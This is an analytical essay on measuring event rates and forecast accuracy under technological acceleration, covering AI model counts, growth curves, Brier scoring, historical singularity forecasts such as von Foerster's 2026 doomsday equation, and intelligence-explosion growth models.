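# How the Rate of Events and the Accuracy of Forecasts Change as Technology Accelerates

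## How event rates and forecast accuracy are measured

Technological acceleration means that technology improves by more each year than it did the year before. In 1958 the mathematician Stanisław Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about progress that keeps speeding up until human affairs, as people know them, cannot continue. That worry raises the questions of whether notable events arrive faster as technological capability grows and, if they do, whether forecasts of particular events get worse.

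Estimates of event rates and forecast accuracy depend heavily on which events are counted and how forecasts are scored. Two careful people can reach different estimates for the same decade if one counts product releases and the other counts discoveries, or if only one of them accepts a forecast as correct when the event happens three years late.

### Event density

Event density is the number of notable events of a stated kind per unit of calendar time, such as incidents per month or new drugs per year. The main difficulty in measuring it is counting the events.

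AI models make a good test case because a research group keeps a public list of notable ones, and Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI (HAI) publishes yearly totals from it. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2025), which used the list as it stood on 17 March 2025, showed a fall from 105 notable models in 2023 to 61 in 2024, a drop of 42%. The chapter suggested possible causes, including larger training runs and the difficulty of finding new modeling approaches. Eleven months later, Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026) put the totals for the same two years at 119 and 98, a drop of 18%. The research group had kept adding models to the list, and the decline had shrunk by more than half. Revisions can also lower a total, as they did for 2018, which went from 51 models to 37.

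The newer chapter counts 95 models for 2025, but it uses a snapshot taken only six weeks after the year ended, so that number is weak evidence of a further slowdown. The web page for Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026) lists 59 American and 35 Chinese models for 2025, while the full chapter lists 50 and 30.

The count depends on the definition of "notable" as much as on when it is taken. Epoch AI's *Inclusion* sets the rules for the list. A model qualifies if it has more than 5,000 citations, more than a million monthly users, the best performance of its time on a recognized benchmark, or comparable historical importance. (Another Epoch AI page puts the citation threshold at 1,000.) It also qualifies if its training cost over $1 million or at least 1% of the record, whichever is greater, or if staff judge it to be as notable as the other models listed. These rules are reasonable,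 but each affects the measured trend. Citations take years to accumulate, so fewer models from recent years qualify. A fixed cost threshold would admit more models every year simply because budgets grew, whereas a threshold tied to the record rises with budgets.

Counts also depend on how thoroughly people searched. In June 2026 the whole database held 215 models from before 2010 and 3,306 from after, but Epoch AI warns that the early entries come from textbooks and reviews rather than a systematic search. A growth curve fitted to those numbers would partly reflect search effort. Lists of milestones in human history have the same weakness over much longer periods.

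Counts of current events can also differ widely depending on who does the counting. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026) compares two tallies of AI incidents, meaning cases where an AI system did harm or nearly did. The AI Incident Database, whose human editors check each submission, lists 362 for 2025. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, runs an automated monitor that scans news in many languages, and it recorded 435 in January 2026 alone. Its six-month average, 326 a month, is about eleven times the database's monthly rate. Human checking gives cleaner records but is slow and favors English-language media and prominent cases. Both tallies are rising steeply, but this could happen even if AI systems fail at a constant rate, because people may be using more of them or more journalists may be covering AI and finding incidents that were already happening.

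The choice of period can reverse a conclusion drawn from the same data. In the newer Stanford series, the number of notable models rose from 33 in 2014 to 119 in 2023, doubling about every five years. If the period starts in 2018 instead, the doubling time is three years, and if it starts in 2023, the count falls. A chart of the running total hides these differences because the total never goes down.

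### Four growth curves

When people say that events come "faster", they usually have one of four curves in mind. Under linear growth, the density of events rises by the same amount each year. Under exponential growth, it rises by the same percentage each year, so it doubles in a fixed time. Under hyperbolic growth, the percentage also rises, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. Under logistic growth, the density follows an S-shaped curve, rising faster and faster until it reaches half its ceiling and then more and more slowly. All four curves in the table start at 10 events a year, with the density initially rising at a rate of one event per year, per year.

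| Curve | Formula | Year 0 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | y = y₀ + at | 10 | 12 | 15 | 18 | 19 | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Exponential | y = y₀e^(rt) | 10 | 12.2 | 16.5 | 22.3 | 24.6 | 27.2 | 73.9 | 546 |
| Hyperbolic | y = C/(t* − t) | 10 | 12.5 | 20 | 50 | 100 | infinite | none | none |
| Logistic | y = K/(1 + be^(−st)) | 10 | 12.2 | 15.9 | 20.2 | 21.8 | 23.3 | 37.6 | 48.7 |

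Here t is time in years and y₀ = 10 is the starting value. The other constants are a = 1, r = 0.1, C = 100, t* = 10, K = 50 (the ceiling), b = 4 and s = 0.125.

At year 2 the curves differ by half an event, but real counts vary much more than that. If events occur independently at an average of 12 a year, the yearly count will often be three or four above or below the average. Nobody could use such counts to tell the curves apart at year 2, and year 5 would not be much easier. By year 9 the hyperbola is four or five times as high as the other curves.

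The hyperbola grows without limit as the date t* approaches because its denominator, the gap t* − t, shrinks toward zero. In the table, y passes a thousand when the gap falls below a tenth of a year, and a million when it falls below about an hour. At t* itself, the formula requires a division by zero. Each doubling of y requires the gap to halve, so the first doubling takes 5 years, the next 2.5, the next 1.25, and the infinite series adds up to 10 years. Exponential growth follows dy/dt = ry, with a constant percentage rate r, while the hyperbola follows dy/dt = y²/C, so its percentage rate, y/C, rises with y.

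No real count reaches infinity, and there is some dispute about what t* means. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) suggests reading it as a date before which something outside the model must take over. On that view, a hyperbola can fit well until the quantity nears some upper bound, much as an exponential can. In the exponential case, subtracting a small term in y² from the right side of dy/dt = ry gives the logistic curve.

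*Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) is more skeptical. It argues that real systems mostly change in steps, and that the infinity disappears in step-by-step versions of these models. For example, applying the growth rule of the table's hyperbola once a year instead of continuously gives a density of about 61 at year 10 and 197 at year 12, which is very fast growth without a singularity. Some writers still take t* as a sign of an approaching transition. One fit put the singularity in the growth of GDP per person at 2005, close to the financial crisis of 2008, but the paper calls such matches essentially coincidental. That seems right, because a formula that contains nothing about banks cannot predict a banking crisis. On its own, t* is poor evidence that any particular event is coming.

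Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that this loop could overcome diminishing returns and significantly speed up AI progress. This is why hyperbolas come up so often in discussions of AI.

### Scoring forecasts

Every forecast has a forecast horizon, the time between making it and the date it is about. Comparing one person's forecasts for next month with another's for the next decade is unfair to the second person, so a fair comparison holds the horizon fixed. (Whether calendar time is the right ruler when technology speeds up is a separate matter.)

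A forecaster can give a probability for an event that either happens or doesn't. Forecasts are well calibrated when these probabilities match how often the events happen, so about 70% of the events given a 70% chance occur. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, compared forecast probabilities with outcomes for 85 rain forecasts at the US Weather Bureau. It rained 7% of the time when the forecast probability was below 20%. When the probability was 80% or more, it rained only half the time, so those forecasts were badly overconfident.

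Someone who forecasts the long-run average every day is well calibrated but gives no information about how tomorrow will differ from any other day. Brier therefore proposed a score that also rewards telling one occasion from another. It squares the difference between each stated probability and the outcome (1 for what happened, 0 for what did not), adds the squares within each forecast, and averages these sums over all the forecasts.

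Suppose someone gives a 70% chance that a company will release a certain product this year, and a 30% chance that it won't. If the company releases it, both gaps between forecast and outcome are 0.3, and the score is the sum of their squares, 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18. If it doesn't, the gaps are 0.7 and the score is 0.98. A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible is 2. Many later writers use only the "yes" half, which halves every score and gives a scale from 0 to 1, so scores from different sources can be compared directly only if they use the same version. On either scale, forecasters get worse scores on average if they exaggerate their confidence. For example, a forecaster who believes the chance is 70% will expect a score of 0.42 on the 0-to-2 scale if they report 70%, but 0.60 if they report 100%.

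A raw score is hard to interpret without a baseline. In Brier's example, it rained on three of the ten occasions forecast. The forecasts scored 0.19, where lower is better. Forecasting a 30% chance of rain every time would have scored 0.42, so the forecasts showed skill.

Forecasts are usually judged against the past average, the benchmark that acceleration is most likely to make unreliable. Suppose a kind of event used to happen in 20% of cases, and a forecaster reasonably keeps answering 20% while the true frequency climbs to 60%. The forecaster now scores 0.80, which is worse than the 0.50 they would get by answering 50% to everything, with no knowledge of the subject. Forecasts about one technology also tend to be wrong together. If AI advances faster than a forecaster expected, fifty of their answers may be wrong for the same reason, so fifty such questions test calibration much less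 well than fifty on unrelated subjects.

Forecasts of quantities and dates need other measures. Level error is how far a forecast quantity is from its true value on a given date. Date error is how far the forecast date of an event is from the date on which it happens. If a forecaster expects the linear row of the table but the world follows the exponential row, the forecast for year 10 is 20 events a year and the true value is 27.2, a level error of 7.2. The forecaster also expects the density to reach 20 at year 10, but it does so just before year 7, a date error of about three years. The two errors need not grow together, so calling a forecast "close" is ambiguous without saying which error is meant.

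The date error of a forecast cannot be calculated until the event happens. If the event is overdue, the error is at least as large as the delay so far. An average over only the events that have happened therefore leaves out some of the most premature forecasts and makes the forecasts look more accurate than they were.

### Capability, discovery and ordinary life

"Acceleration" can refer to AI capability, to inventions and discoveries such as new drugs or mathematical proofs, or to changes in ordinary life, such as how people work, travel and look after each other. Any of these can speed up while the others do not, and people arguing about the pace of change often switch between them without noticing.

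In *What Is Social Acceleration?*, the sociologist Hartmut Rosa objects to this kind of conflation. He defines acceleration broadly, as an increase in quantity per unit of time, and separates faster technology from faster social change and a faster pace of life. He finds no direct logical or causal connection between them. Unlike the categories above, his have no separate place for discoveries, but his argument still applies. A faster train gives people more free time if they make the same journeys as before. They have less of it only if the distance they travel grows more than speed does. If distance triples while speed doubles, for example, they spend 50% more time travelling.

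The evidence Rosa cites fits this. Car owners traveled further or more often rather than spending less time traveling. An American survey of 2,406 people in 1975 found that household appliances saved their owners little or no time. Researchers have to measure whether a technology changes daily life, and in which direction.

AI figures show a similar gap between inputs and events. According to Stanford HAI, the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, yet the count of notable models was lower in 2025 than in 2023, even allowing for some later additions to the list. One rate therefore can't be inferred from the other. Neither rate settles whether AI progress sped up, because computing capacity is only one ingredient of capability and a model release is only one kind of event.

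Forecasts of a capability should also be kept separate from forecasts of a change in ordinary life. For example, if one person predicts that AI will pass a medical exam by a certain year and another predicts that most patients will consult an AI before a doctor by that year, we can't use the exam result to judge the second prediction.

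## The view that milestones follow one accelerating curve

A milestone is an event that a list-maker counts as a major break in history or technology, such as the invention of farming or the steam engine. Some writers believe that milestones have come closer together in a regular pattern for thousands or even billions of years. If they are right, people could forecast the rate of future milestones without knowing what they will be, just as an insurer can forecast the number of house fires without knowing which houses will burn.

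### Henry Adams's square roots

The American historian Henry Adams proposed such a law in "The Rule of Phase Applied to History", an essay he dated 1 January 1909, which appears in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*. Adams divided history into phases, each with its own way of thinking, and supposed that thought passes abruptly from one phase to the next, as water turns to steam.

To find the timing, he first compared human progress with a comet falling toward the sun, but the comet sped up far too slowly. He estimated that society had about a thousand times as much power in 1900 as in 1800, or ten doublings. So he borrowed a "law of squares" from electricity, in which the average speed of each phase is the square of the previous phase's average speed. Applied to time, the law makes the length of each phase the square root of the length of the one before.

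Adams's Mechanical Phase lasted 300 years, from 1600, with Galileo, Bacon and Descartes, to 1900, around the discovery of radium. He calculated the length of each phase as the square root of the length of the one before, in years, so the preceding Religious Phase had lasted 90,000 years. The Electric Phase would last about 17.5 years by his rounding and end in 1917. An Ethereal Phase would then last about 4 years, end in 1921 and bring thought "to the limit of its possibilities". If the Mechanical Phase instead lasted 400 years, until 2000, the next two phases would take 20 and 4.5 years, and the end would come in about 2025.

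Adams left open what would happen then. Thought might settle into a long stationary period, or people might gain control of cosmic forces. Neither date was therefore tied to an event that anyone could check.

Korotayev, in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*, describes Adams's calculation as apparently the first attempt to calculate a singularity from human history, and he notes how close its date of 2025 is to later estimates. The closeness is luck, because the rule gives different answers in different units. Three hundred years is 3,600 months, and the square root of 3,600 is 60, so the Electric Phase would last 60 months, or five years. Counted in centuries, it would last 173 years. The result also depends on the starting dates. Adams thought a physicist might reasonably end the Mechanical Phase around 1870, when the dynamo came into use, but then the final phase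 would have ended in about 1890, well before he wrote the essay.

### The population equation

In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published a much better-founded curve in the journal *Science*. They started from the observation that crowding slows the growth of most animal populations, because the animals compete. People, they argued, can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might protect and support its members better and therefore grow by a higher percentage. Growth of that kind is hyperbolic. They fitted their equation to 24 estimates of world population over about two thousand years and got

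N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. With an exponent so close to 1, this is almost a simple hyperbola, and it reaches infinity in mid-November 2026. The margin of error was 5.5 years either way, so nobody could have calculated the day. Friday, 13 November 2026 would have been von Foerster's 115th birthday, as NDTV's *The World Was Supposed To End Today* (2026) points out.

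"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" gave a good argument for taking the curve seriously, which was that estimates of the date when it would reach infinity seemed to be converging. According to the paper's calculations, Charlemagne could have predicted that date to within 300 years from the population data available in his time, Elizabeth I to within 110 years and Napoleon to within 30.

Demographers disliked the paper, and one of them, Harold Dorn, wrote in 1962 that the forecast would set a record for how quickly it proved unreliable, according to The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026). The forecast held up for about three decades. During the 1970s and 1980s the equation did better than many demographers' projections, according to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026). Umpleby lists a 1987 follow-up in *Science* titled "World Population: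 Still Ahead of Schedule". The mathematician Brad Willms writes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that in 1994, halfway to the predicted date, the population was still larger than the curve predicted, but the historian Alan MacEachern says it began to fall behind around 1993.

Korotayev dates the population's departure from the curve to the early 1970s. Most of the disagreement over the date comes from the constants in the formula. He rounds the exponent to 1 and uses a larger numerator, 215 billion, which puts his curve higher. For 1990, the original formula gives about 5.1 billion people and his version gives about 5.8 billion, while the true figure was about 5.3 billion. The choice of constants hardly affects the fit over two thousand years, but it moves the apparent end of the trend by twenty years.

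For 2025, the formula gave a world population of about 131 billion, sixteen times the true figure of about 8.2 billion. Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they’re wrong* (2026) reports that researchers held a "Doomsday Conference" in Vienna on the predicted date in November 2026.

The curve failed because people had fewer children. The world's birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960, about the cut that von Foerster and his colleagues had said would hold the population steady. They had imagined that governments would have to bring it about, perhaps by taxing large families. Even if the birth rate had not fallen, the population could not have followed the curve to its end. Critics pointed out that a population cannot double in less than the nine months of a pregnancy, and the formula required it to do so from the middle of 2025.

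In Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*, the demographer Dalkhat Ediev says that the curve fits unusually well from 1600 to about 1950. The economist Javier Birchenall argues that the mistake was treating temporary demographic changes as timeless laws. The margin of 5.5 years shows the danger of that mistake, because it covered uncertainty about the date if the trend continued but not the chance that the trend would stop.

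The paper said that population would approach infinity *if* it kept growing as before. Korotayev thinks its main point was that the old pattern was about to end, and on that reading von Foerster was right.

### The milestone lists

In 2002 Theodore Modis, a physicist turned forecaster, compiled 28 milestones from thirteen sources. They run from the Big Bang to the internet and the sequencing of the human genome, which he groups together at 1995. The futurist Ray Kurzweil used Modis's data in his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) as part of his case for a singularity around 2045. Meanwhile the Russian physicist Alexander Panov had made his own list of 20 transitions, starting with the origin of life.

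Kurzweil plotted the time from each milestone to the next. Panov instead divided one year by that time, which gives the event density in milestones per year. Korotayev applied Panov's method to the list that Kurzweil had taken from Modis, without the Big Bang. The best fit was

rate = 2.054 / (2029 − t)

with an R² of 0.999. (R² is the share of the variation in the data that a curve accounts for, and 1 is a perfect fit.) In plainer terms, each milestone arrives after about half of the time that was left until 2029. The table compares some gaps in the list with those from the formula.

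| Milestone | Years before 2000 | Years to next milestone, in the list | Years to next milestone, by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| First multicellular life | 1 billion | 570 million | 487 million |
| First stone tools | 2.2 million | 1.65 million | 1.07 million |
| Agriculture | 11,000 | 6,100 | 5,400 |
| Renaissance, printing press | 539 | 314 | 277 |
| Industrial revolution | 225 | 125 | 124 |
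| Modern physics, radio, cars | 100 | 50 | 63 |
| DNA structure, transistor, nuclear energy | 50 | 45 | 38 |

Kurzweil calls this pattern exponential, but Korotayev points out that it is hyperbolic.

Panov's list gave almost the same result, with a numerator of 1.886, an exponent of 1.01 and a singularity in 2027. This agreement is the best evidence for a regular law, because Modis and Panov worked without knowing of each other and the two bibliographies that Korotayev compared have no source in common. Only one item, the origin of life, has roughly the same name and date in both lists. Korotayev had serious doubts about both lists but began to take them seriously when their equations nearly matched. He still has many complaints about their descriptions and dates.

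Population growth is also a plausible mechanism for the acceleration in human history, because more people means more potential inventors, and better technology supports more people. Alexey Fomin, who worked on Panov's list, found that world population had grown by roughly the same factor, about 2.8, between each pair of transitions in human history. If population follows a hyperbola, each such increase takes less time than the last, and the intervals between milestones shrink at the same rate. Korotayev reports a correlation of 0.997 between world population and the rate of Panov's transitions. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because any two series that rise steeply at the end will correlate strongly, whether or not they are connected. Population growth also can't explain the acceleration over the first four billion years, before there were people.

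If the curve continued, the formula would put the milestones after the internet (1995) in about 2012, 2020, 2024 and 2026, then at ever shorter intervals until 2029. Korotayev sees no reason to expect technology to speed up by orders of magnitude around 2029. He interprets the date as a sign of an inflection point, after which the pace of change slows over the long term, and thinks the slowdown began some decades ago, as it did with population. He also regards it as largely a coincidence that Panov's list and von Foerster's equation both give 2027.

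So the person who found the near-perfect fit expects milestones to stop following the curve, as does Panov. Panov calculated a singularity date of 2004 from his own list of milestones, then turned to studying the slowdown of science.

### Modis's logistic curve

Modis also expects a slowdown, but he builds it into his model. *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (Modis, 2025) restricts the list to human history, starting with the control of fire 700,000 years ago. Modis collected 128 events from Carl Sagan's "Cosmic Calendar", from a Nobel-winning biochemist, from a list he had drawn up with a colleague, and from ChatGPT, whose suggestions he checked and edited. A few other scientists suggested one or two events each. He plotted the events on a timeline, found 14 clusters, and used the average date of each cluster as a milestone. The fourteenth is AI, which he dates to 2023.

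The next step is to put a number on each milestone. Modis defines its importance as the complexity it adds to human life multiplied by the time until the next milestone. He reasons that a change matters more if it is bigger or if it stands unchallenged for longer. He then assumes that all 14 milestones are equally important. It follows that

complexity added = importance / years to the next milestone

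so milestones that come close together must each have added a lot of complexity. With importance set to 1, a milestone followed by a 50-year gap adds 0.02 units.

Finally, Modis fits a curve to these values. He assumes that total complexity grows along a logistic curve, so the amount added by each milestone rises to a peak and then falls. The horizontal axis shows the milestone's number instead of its date because the dates are unevenly spaced. In the fit to all 128 events, the peak comes at number 13.75, just before the AI milestone.

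The curve gives AI a value of 0.0350, and 1 divided by 0.0350 is about 29 years, so it forecasts the next milestone for 2052. A second fit, using only the 56 events that appear at least twice in the data, gives 2050. Later gaps grow longer, with milestones expected around 2085 to 2092 and 2142 to 2163. Modis suggests the next milestone might be a group of advances in fields such as bioengineering, neuroscience and quantum computing.

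Earlier forecasts from the same approach give some idea of its accuracy. *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (Modis, 2024) compared logistic and exponential fits to Modis's older list of milestones. Because he numbered the milestones in order, exponential growth shrinks the gaps between them by a constant factor, so they converge on a finite date, as they do on Korotayev's hyperbola. The exponential fit predicted new milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, but Modis saw none of comparable importance. The logistic fit predicted the next milestone in 2033, and he had named AI as a candidate for it.

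Modis now writes that AI arrived ten years early. He expected it 38 years after the internet milestone of 1995, but the gap was 28 years. His forecast was still more accurate than the exponential fit, which had predicted five milestones by 2021. However, Modis himself determined the outcome by deciding that AI counted as a milestone and that it arrived in 2023.

Another problem with assuming equal importance is that a milestone's complexity then depends entirely on when the next one comes, so nobody yet knows the value for AI. If an equally important breakthrough had come in 2026, three years after AI, the formula would have given AI a complexity of 0.33, almost ten times the forecast, even though nothing about AI would be different. This does make the model easy to refute, because another equally important milestone before about 2035 would count heavily against it.

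No data yet cover the falling half of the curve. A logistic curve is symmetric, so on Modis's numbered axis the gaps between milestones must lengthen after the peak just as they shortened before it. The forecast for the 2050s depends on this assumption.

### Selection, memory and goodness of fit

Neither list defines a milestone precisely enough for two people to independently compile the same one. Modis's older list gives the first orangutan the same standing as democracy and the city-states of Greece. All eight of its milestones between 55 million and 200,000 years ago involve primates. A history of whales or grasses would have milestones at different dates.

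Adding or omitting a single milestone changes the apparent trend most near the present. If AI, dated to 2023, is added to the older list, the gaps since the Renaissance are 314, 125, 50, 45 and 28 years. They keep shrinking, though more slowly at the end, which is consistent with Modis's view. But one could also reasonably add the microprocessor, which appeared in 1971. The last four gaps would then be 50, 21, 24 and 28 years, and milestones would seem to have been slowing down for half a century.

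Memory may be an even bigger problem, as Modis points out. People remember recent events better than older ones, and he concedes that this alone could produce the pattern of crowding. He recalls being told that he should have included Facebook because it was just as important as the internet. He wondered whether Thomas Edison would have agreed, or whether anyone will know what Facebook was in a thousand years.

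It could even produce the same equation. Suppose a historian thinks of the past in powers of ten and picks about three events from each: three from between 100 and 1,000 years ago, three from between 1,000 and 10,000 years ago, and so on. The gaps are then proportional to the age of the events, so the rate of milestones is a constant divided by the time before the present. This is a hyperbola that goes to infinity close to the date when the historian made the list, so a historian who did the same thing in 1700 would find a singularity near 1700.

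Modis answers first that the most important events are likely to survive in memory for 700,000 years. His second answer is that his forecasts depend largely on the six milestones since the Renaissance, and that people are unlikely to have forgotten a major event from so short a period. The second answer is a fairly strong defense of his own model, but it doesn't defend a hyperbola that spans billions of years or address the opposite mistake of overrating recent events.

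His method of grouping events may also create some of the pattern. He sorts them into time bins that get geometrically wider the further back they go. In the version with 56 major events, each occupied bin becomes one milestone. Such bins will produce wide gaps between early milestones and narrow gaps between recent ones, almost regardless of what happened.

The agreement between Modis's and Panov's lists is weaker evidence than it seems, for similar reasons. Modis and Panov used different books, but the people who wrote them shared much of the same scientific knowledge and interest in human origins. Two historians who both cover recent times in more detail can choose different events and still get the same curve.

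An R² of 0.999 means little here, because R² compares a curve's errors with the total spread of the data. The rates in Modis's older list range from one milestone in six billion years to one in 45 years, a factor of more than a hundred million. On a logarithmic scale, even large errors are small compared with that spread. A formula that was wrong by a factor of two at every point would still score about 0.98. In the table, the actual gap after the first stone tools is more than 50% longer than the formula gives.

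The way the graph is drawn also raises the R². The gap between one event and the next must be shorter than the first event's age, so gaps and ages are bound to rise together. If chance alone set each gap somewhere between a quarter and three-quarters of the event's age, a hyperbola would still fit a list of about 27 events covering the same range with an R² of roughly 0.997. We therefore can't tell from the high R² whether the milestones follow a precise law or the gaps just loosely tend to shrink.

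The fit also provides very little information about the singularity date. For an event 5,000 years ago, moving the date from 2029 to 2004 changes the remaining time by half a percent, which is far too little to show up in the fit. Only the last few milestones can determine the date, and people disagree most about those. This is how Panov could get 2004 and Korotayev 2027 from the same list.

Even so, major technologies clearly arrived faster in the last few centuries than in the Stone Age. Population estimates, which don't depend on which milestones someone chooses, also show acceleration. Although the ancient estimates are rough, they show that population grew faster than exponentially until the 1960s. But the lists of milestones can't show how regular the acceleration was, and they are no basis for forecasting how many milestones the next decade will bring.

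### Innovation per head and the cost of ideas

A longer list is less sensitive to the choice of any one event. In *A Possible Declining Trend for Worldwide Innovation*, the physicist Jonathan Huebner (2005) took more than 7,000 innovations from a reference book on the history of science and technology and divided the number per year by the world's population. This rate peaked in 1873 and then fell, while American patents per person peaked around 1915. Huebner's fitted curve projected that the worldwide rate would fall to its Dark Ages level by about 2024.

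Korotayev cites this work as evidence that a slowdown has begun. However, event density can rise even while the rate per person falls. The world had about 1.4 billion people in 1873 and 6.5 billion in 2005, so the rate per person could fall by three-quarters while total innovations per year still rose. Huebner's result is stronger evidence against the proposed mechanism, because hyperbolic growth requires each person to remain at least about as inventive as before while the population grows.

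Kurzweil replied that Huebner's list was arbitrary, an objection that applies at least as strongly to a list of 27 milestones. The futurist John Smart argued that much modern innovation happens inside machines, where the compilers of reference books don't notice it. Historians may also need decades to recognize which recent inventions matter. Huebner's figures therefore undercount recent innovation and are weakest for the most recent decades. The memory effect biases the milestone lists in the opposite direction, so a list can be biased either way depending on who compiles it and how.

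Instead of counting events, the economists Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, compared the growth that research produces with the number of researchers needed to produce it. They found that doubling the number of transistors on a computer chip every two years took about 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Across the American economy as a whole, they found that research productivity halved about every 13 years.

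One objection is that they measure output as a percentage growth rate, so going from a thousand transistors to two thousand counts the same as going from a billion to two billion, although the second step adds a million times as many. *Growth Is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag, Liang and colleagues, 2025) raises another objection. It follows American firms over 46 years, finds that patents per researcher increased, and attributes the weaker growth to other causes. This does not settle the question, because companies can file more patents without inventing more.

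If Bloom and his colleagues are right, research effort has to double every 13 years just to keep growth steady. Countries have managed this by training more scientists and moving a larger share of workers into research, but neither can go on forever, and slowing population growth will eventually limit the supply of new researchers. AI that can do research would add to that effort without depending on the birth rate.

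## The view that self-improving AI packs decades of events into years

Population growth could explain why milestones came more often over the last few thousand years, but it has slowed. Some writers expect recursive self-improvement by AI to replace it as the driver of acceleration. Estimating a rate of events from that feedback loop requires assumptions about how much research AI does as it improves, how much progress that research brings, and how many notable events come with a given amount of progress. Nearly all the mathematics concerns research and progress, and most writers simply assume that events keep pace with progress.

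### Good, Solomonoff and Yudkowsky

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, usually cited as 1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

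This argument doesn't specify how fast the explosion would happen. If each machine took twice as long to design as the one before, the explosion would be very slow. The philosopher David Chalmers reconstructed the argument in *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) and allowed decades for each step beyond human-level AI, though he thought "within years" would also be reasonable.

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, added the timetable. The cost of computing was halving about every four years, and he assumed that the pace depended on the number of computer scientists. If AI doubled the size of their community, the cost would halve every two years. He wrote this as two equations:

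dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

Here c is the size of the community, human and artificial, as a multiple of its size at the start, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys, which also starts at 1. R is yearly spending on AI researchers. At R = 1, a year's spending at starting prices would buy as much research capacity as the whole human community has. A is (ln 2)/4, or about 0.173, which gives the four-year halving time when c is 1. Together the equations give

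dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

Because of the squared term, c grows hyperbolically and reaches infinity at a finite date for any positive R. That takes about 4.5 years if R is 1, 11 years if R is 0.1 and 21.5 years if R is 0.01. Increasing spending a hundredfold, from an R of 0.01 to 1, therefore brings the date forward by only 17 years.

Solomonoff guessed that hardware to match one human brain cost $10 million in 1985 and that the price would fall a thousandfold in 40 years. Ten thousand such machines, about enough to match the world's computer scientists, would then cost $100 million in about 2025. Spending $10 million a year on them from then on would lead to what he called the "infinity point" around 2036. He warned that infinities like this usually mean the equations have stopped being valid, but he expected growth of at least a hundredfold over those 11 years.

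He then used this growth to estimate the pace of events. The previous hundred years had brought relativity, cars, airplanes, quantum mechanics, space travel, nuclear power, lasers and computers. With a scientific community a hundred times as large, people might see as many developments of that kind in a single year.

His argument depends mostly on his second equation, and the history of computer chips is evidence against it. By his rule, the 18-fold increase in chip researchers that Bloom and his colleagues found should have cut the doubling time for transistors to about six weeks, but it stayed at two years.

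Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, gave a short version of the argument in his essay "Staring Into the Singularity", which he announced on a mailing list in November 1996 (Yudkowsky, 1996, *Sites*). He supposed that computing speed doubles with every two years of work. Once AIs do the work, the first doubling takes two years. The AIs then think twice as fast, so they do the next two years of work in one calendar year, and the doublings after that take six months, three months and so on. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four years. After ten doublings, the AIs run 1,024 times as fast as at the start, and less than a day and a half of the four years remains.

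Chalmers calls this a speed explosion and notes that it is logically independent of Good's intelligence explosion, since machines could become faster without becoming more intelligent, or the reverse. The two could also happen together. If every two years of work also made the machines 10% more intelligent, both speed and intelligence would pass every finite level within four years. Physical limits would stop this at some point, but Chalmers thinks human brains are probably nowhere near those limits.

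Yudkowsky's essay predicted a singularity by 2021. He later marked it obsolete, and Chalmers notes that Yudkowsky no longer endorses its date or its argument from hardware trends. The essay's weakest assumption is that the thousandth doubling takes no more work than the first. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky treated this as an open question about the returns on "cognitive reinvestment", or how much more intelligence an AI gains by using its intelligence to improve itself.

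### The condition for acceleration

Economists usually ask that question about software, meaning the algorithms and data that turn computing power into ability. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines progress in software by the computing power needed to train an AI to a given level of ability, so software that halves this amount counts as twice as good.

Let S be the level of software and I the total amount of research that people and AIs have ever done on it, and suppose that

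S = I^r

Each doubling of total research then brings r doublings of software. This accounts for diminishing returns, because a research team of constant size takes longer each time to double the total.

Now suppose that AIs do all the research on a fixed stock of computer chips. Software that is twice as efficient lets a company run twice as many AI researchers, so research effort is proportional to S:

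dI/dt = kS

where k is a constant. The percentage growth rate of S is r times the percentage growth rate of I, which is kS/I. Since I = S^(1/r), this gives

growth rate of S = rkS/I = rkS^(1 − 1/r)

If r is greater than 1, the exponent is positive, so the software's percentage growth rate rises as it improves, and growth is hyperbolic. If r is 1, the rate is constant and growth is exponential. If r is less than 1, software keeps improving, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

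More precisely, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. The table shows what follows if the first doubling takes six months.

| r | Length of each doubling, relative to the one before | Months for ten doublings | Months for all doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 6,138 | no limit |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 148 | no limit |
| 1 | 1.00 | 60 | no limit |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 38 | 55 |
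| 1.5 | 0.79 | 26 | 29 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 19.8 | 20.5 |
| infinite | 0.50 | 12.0 | 12 |

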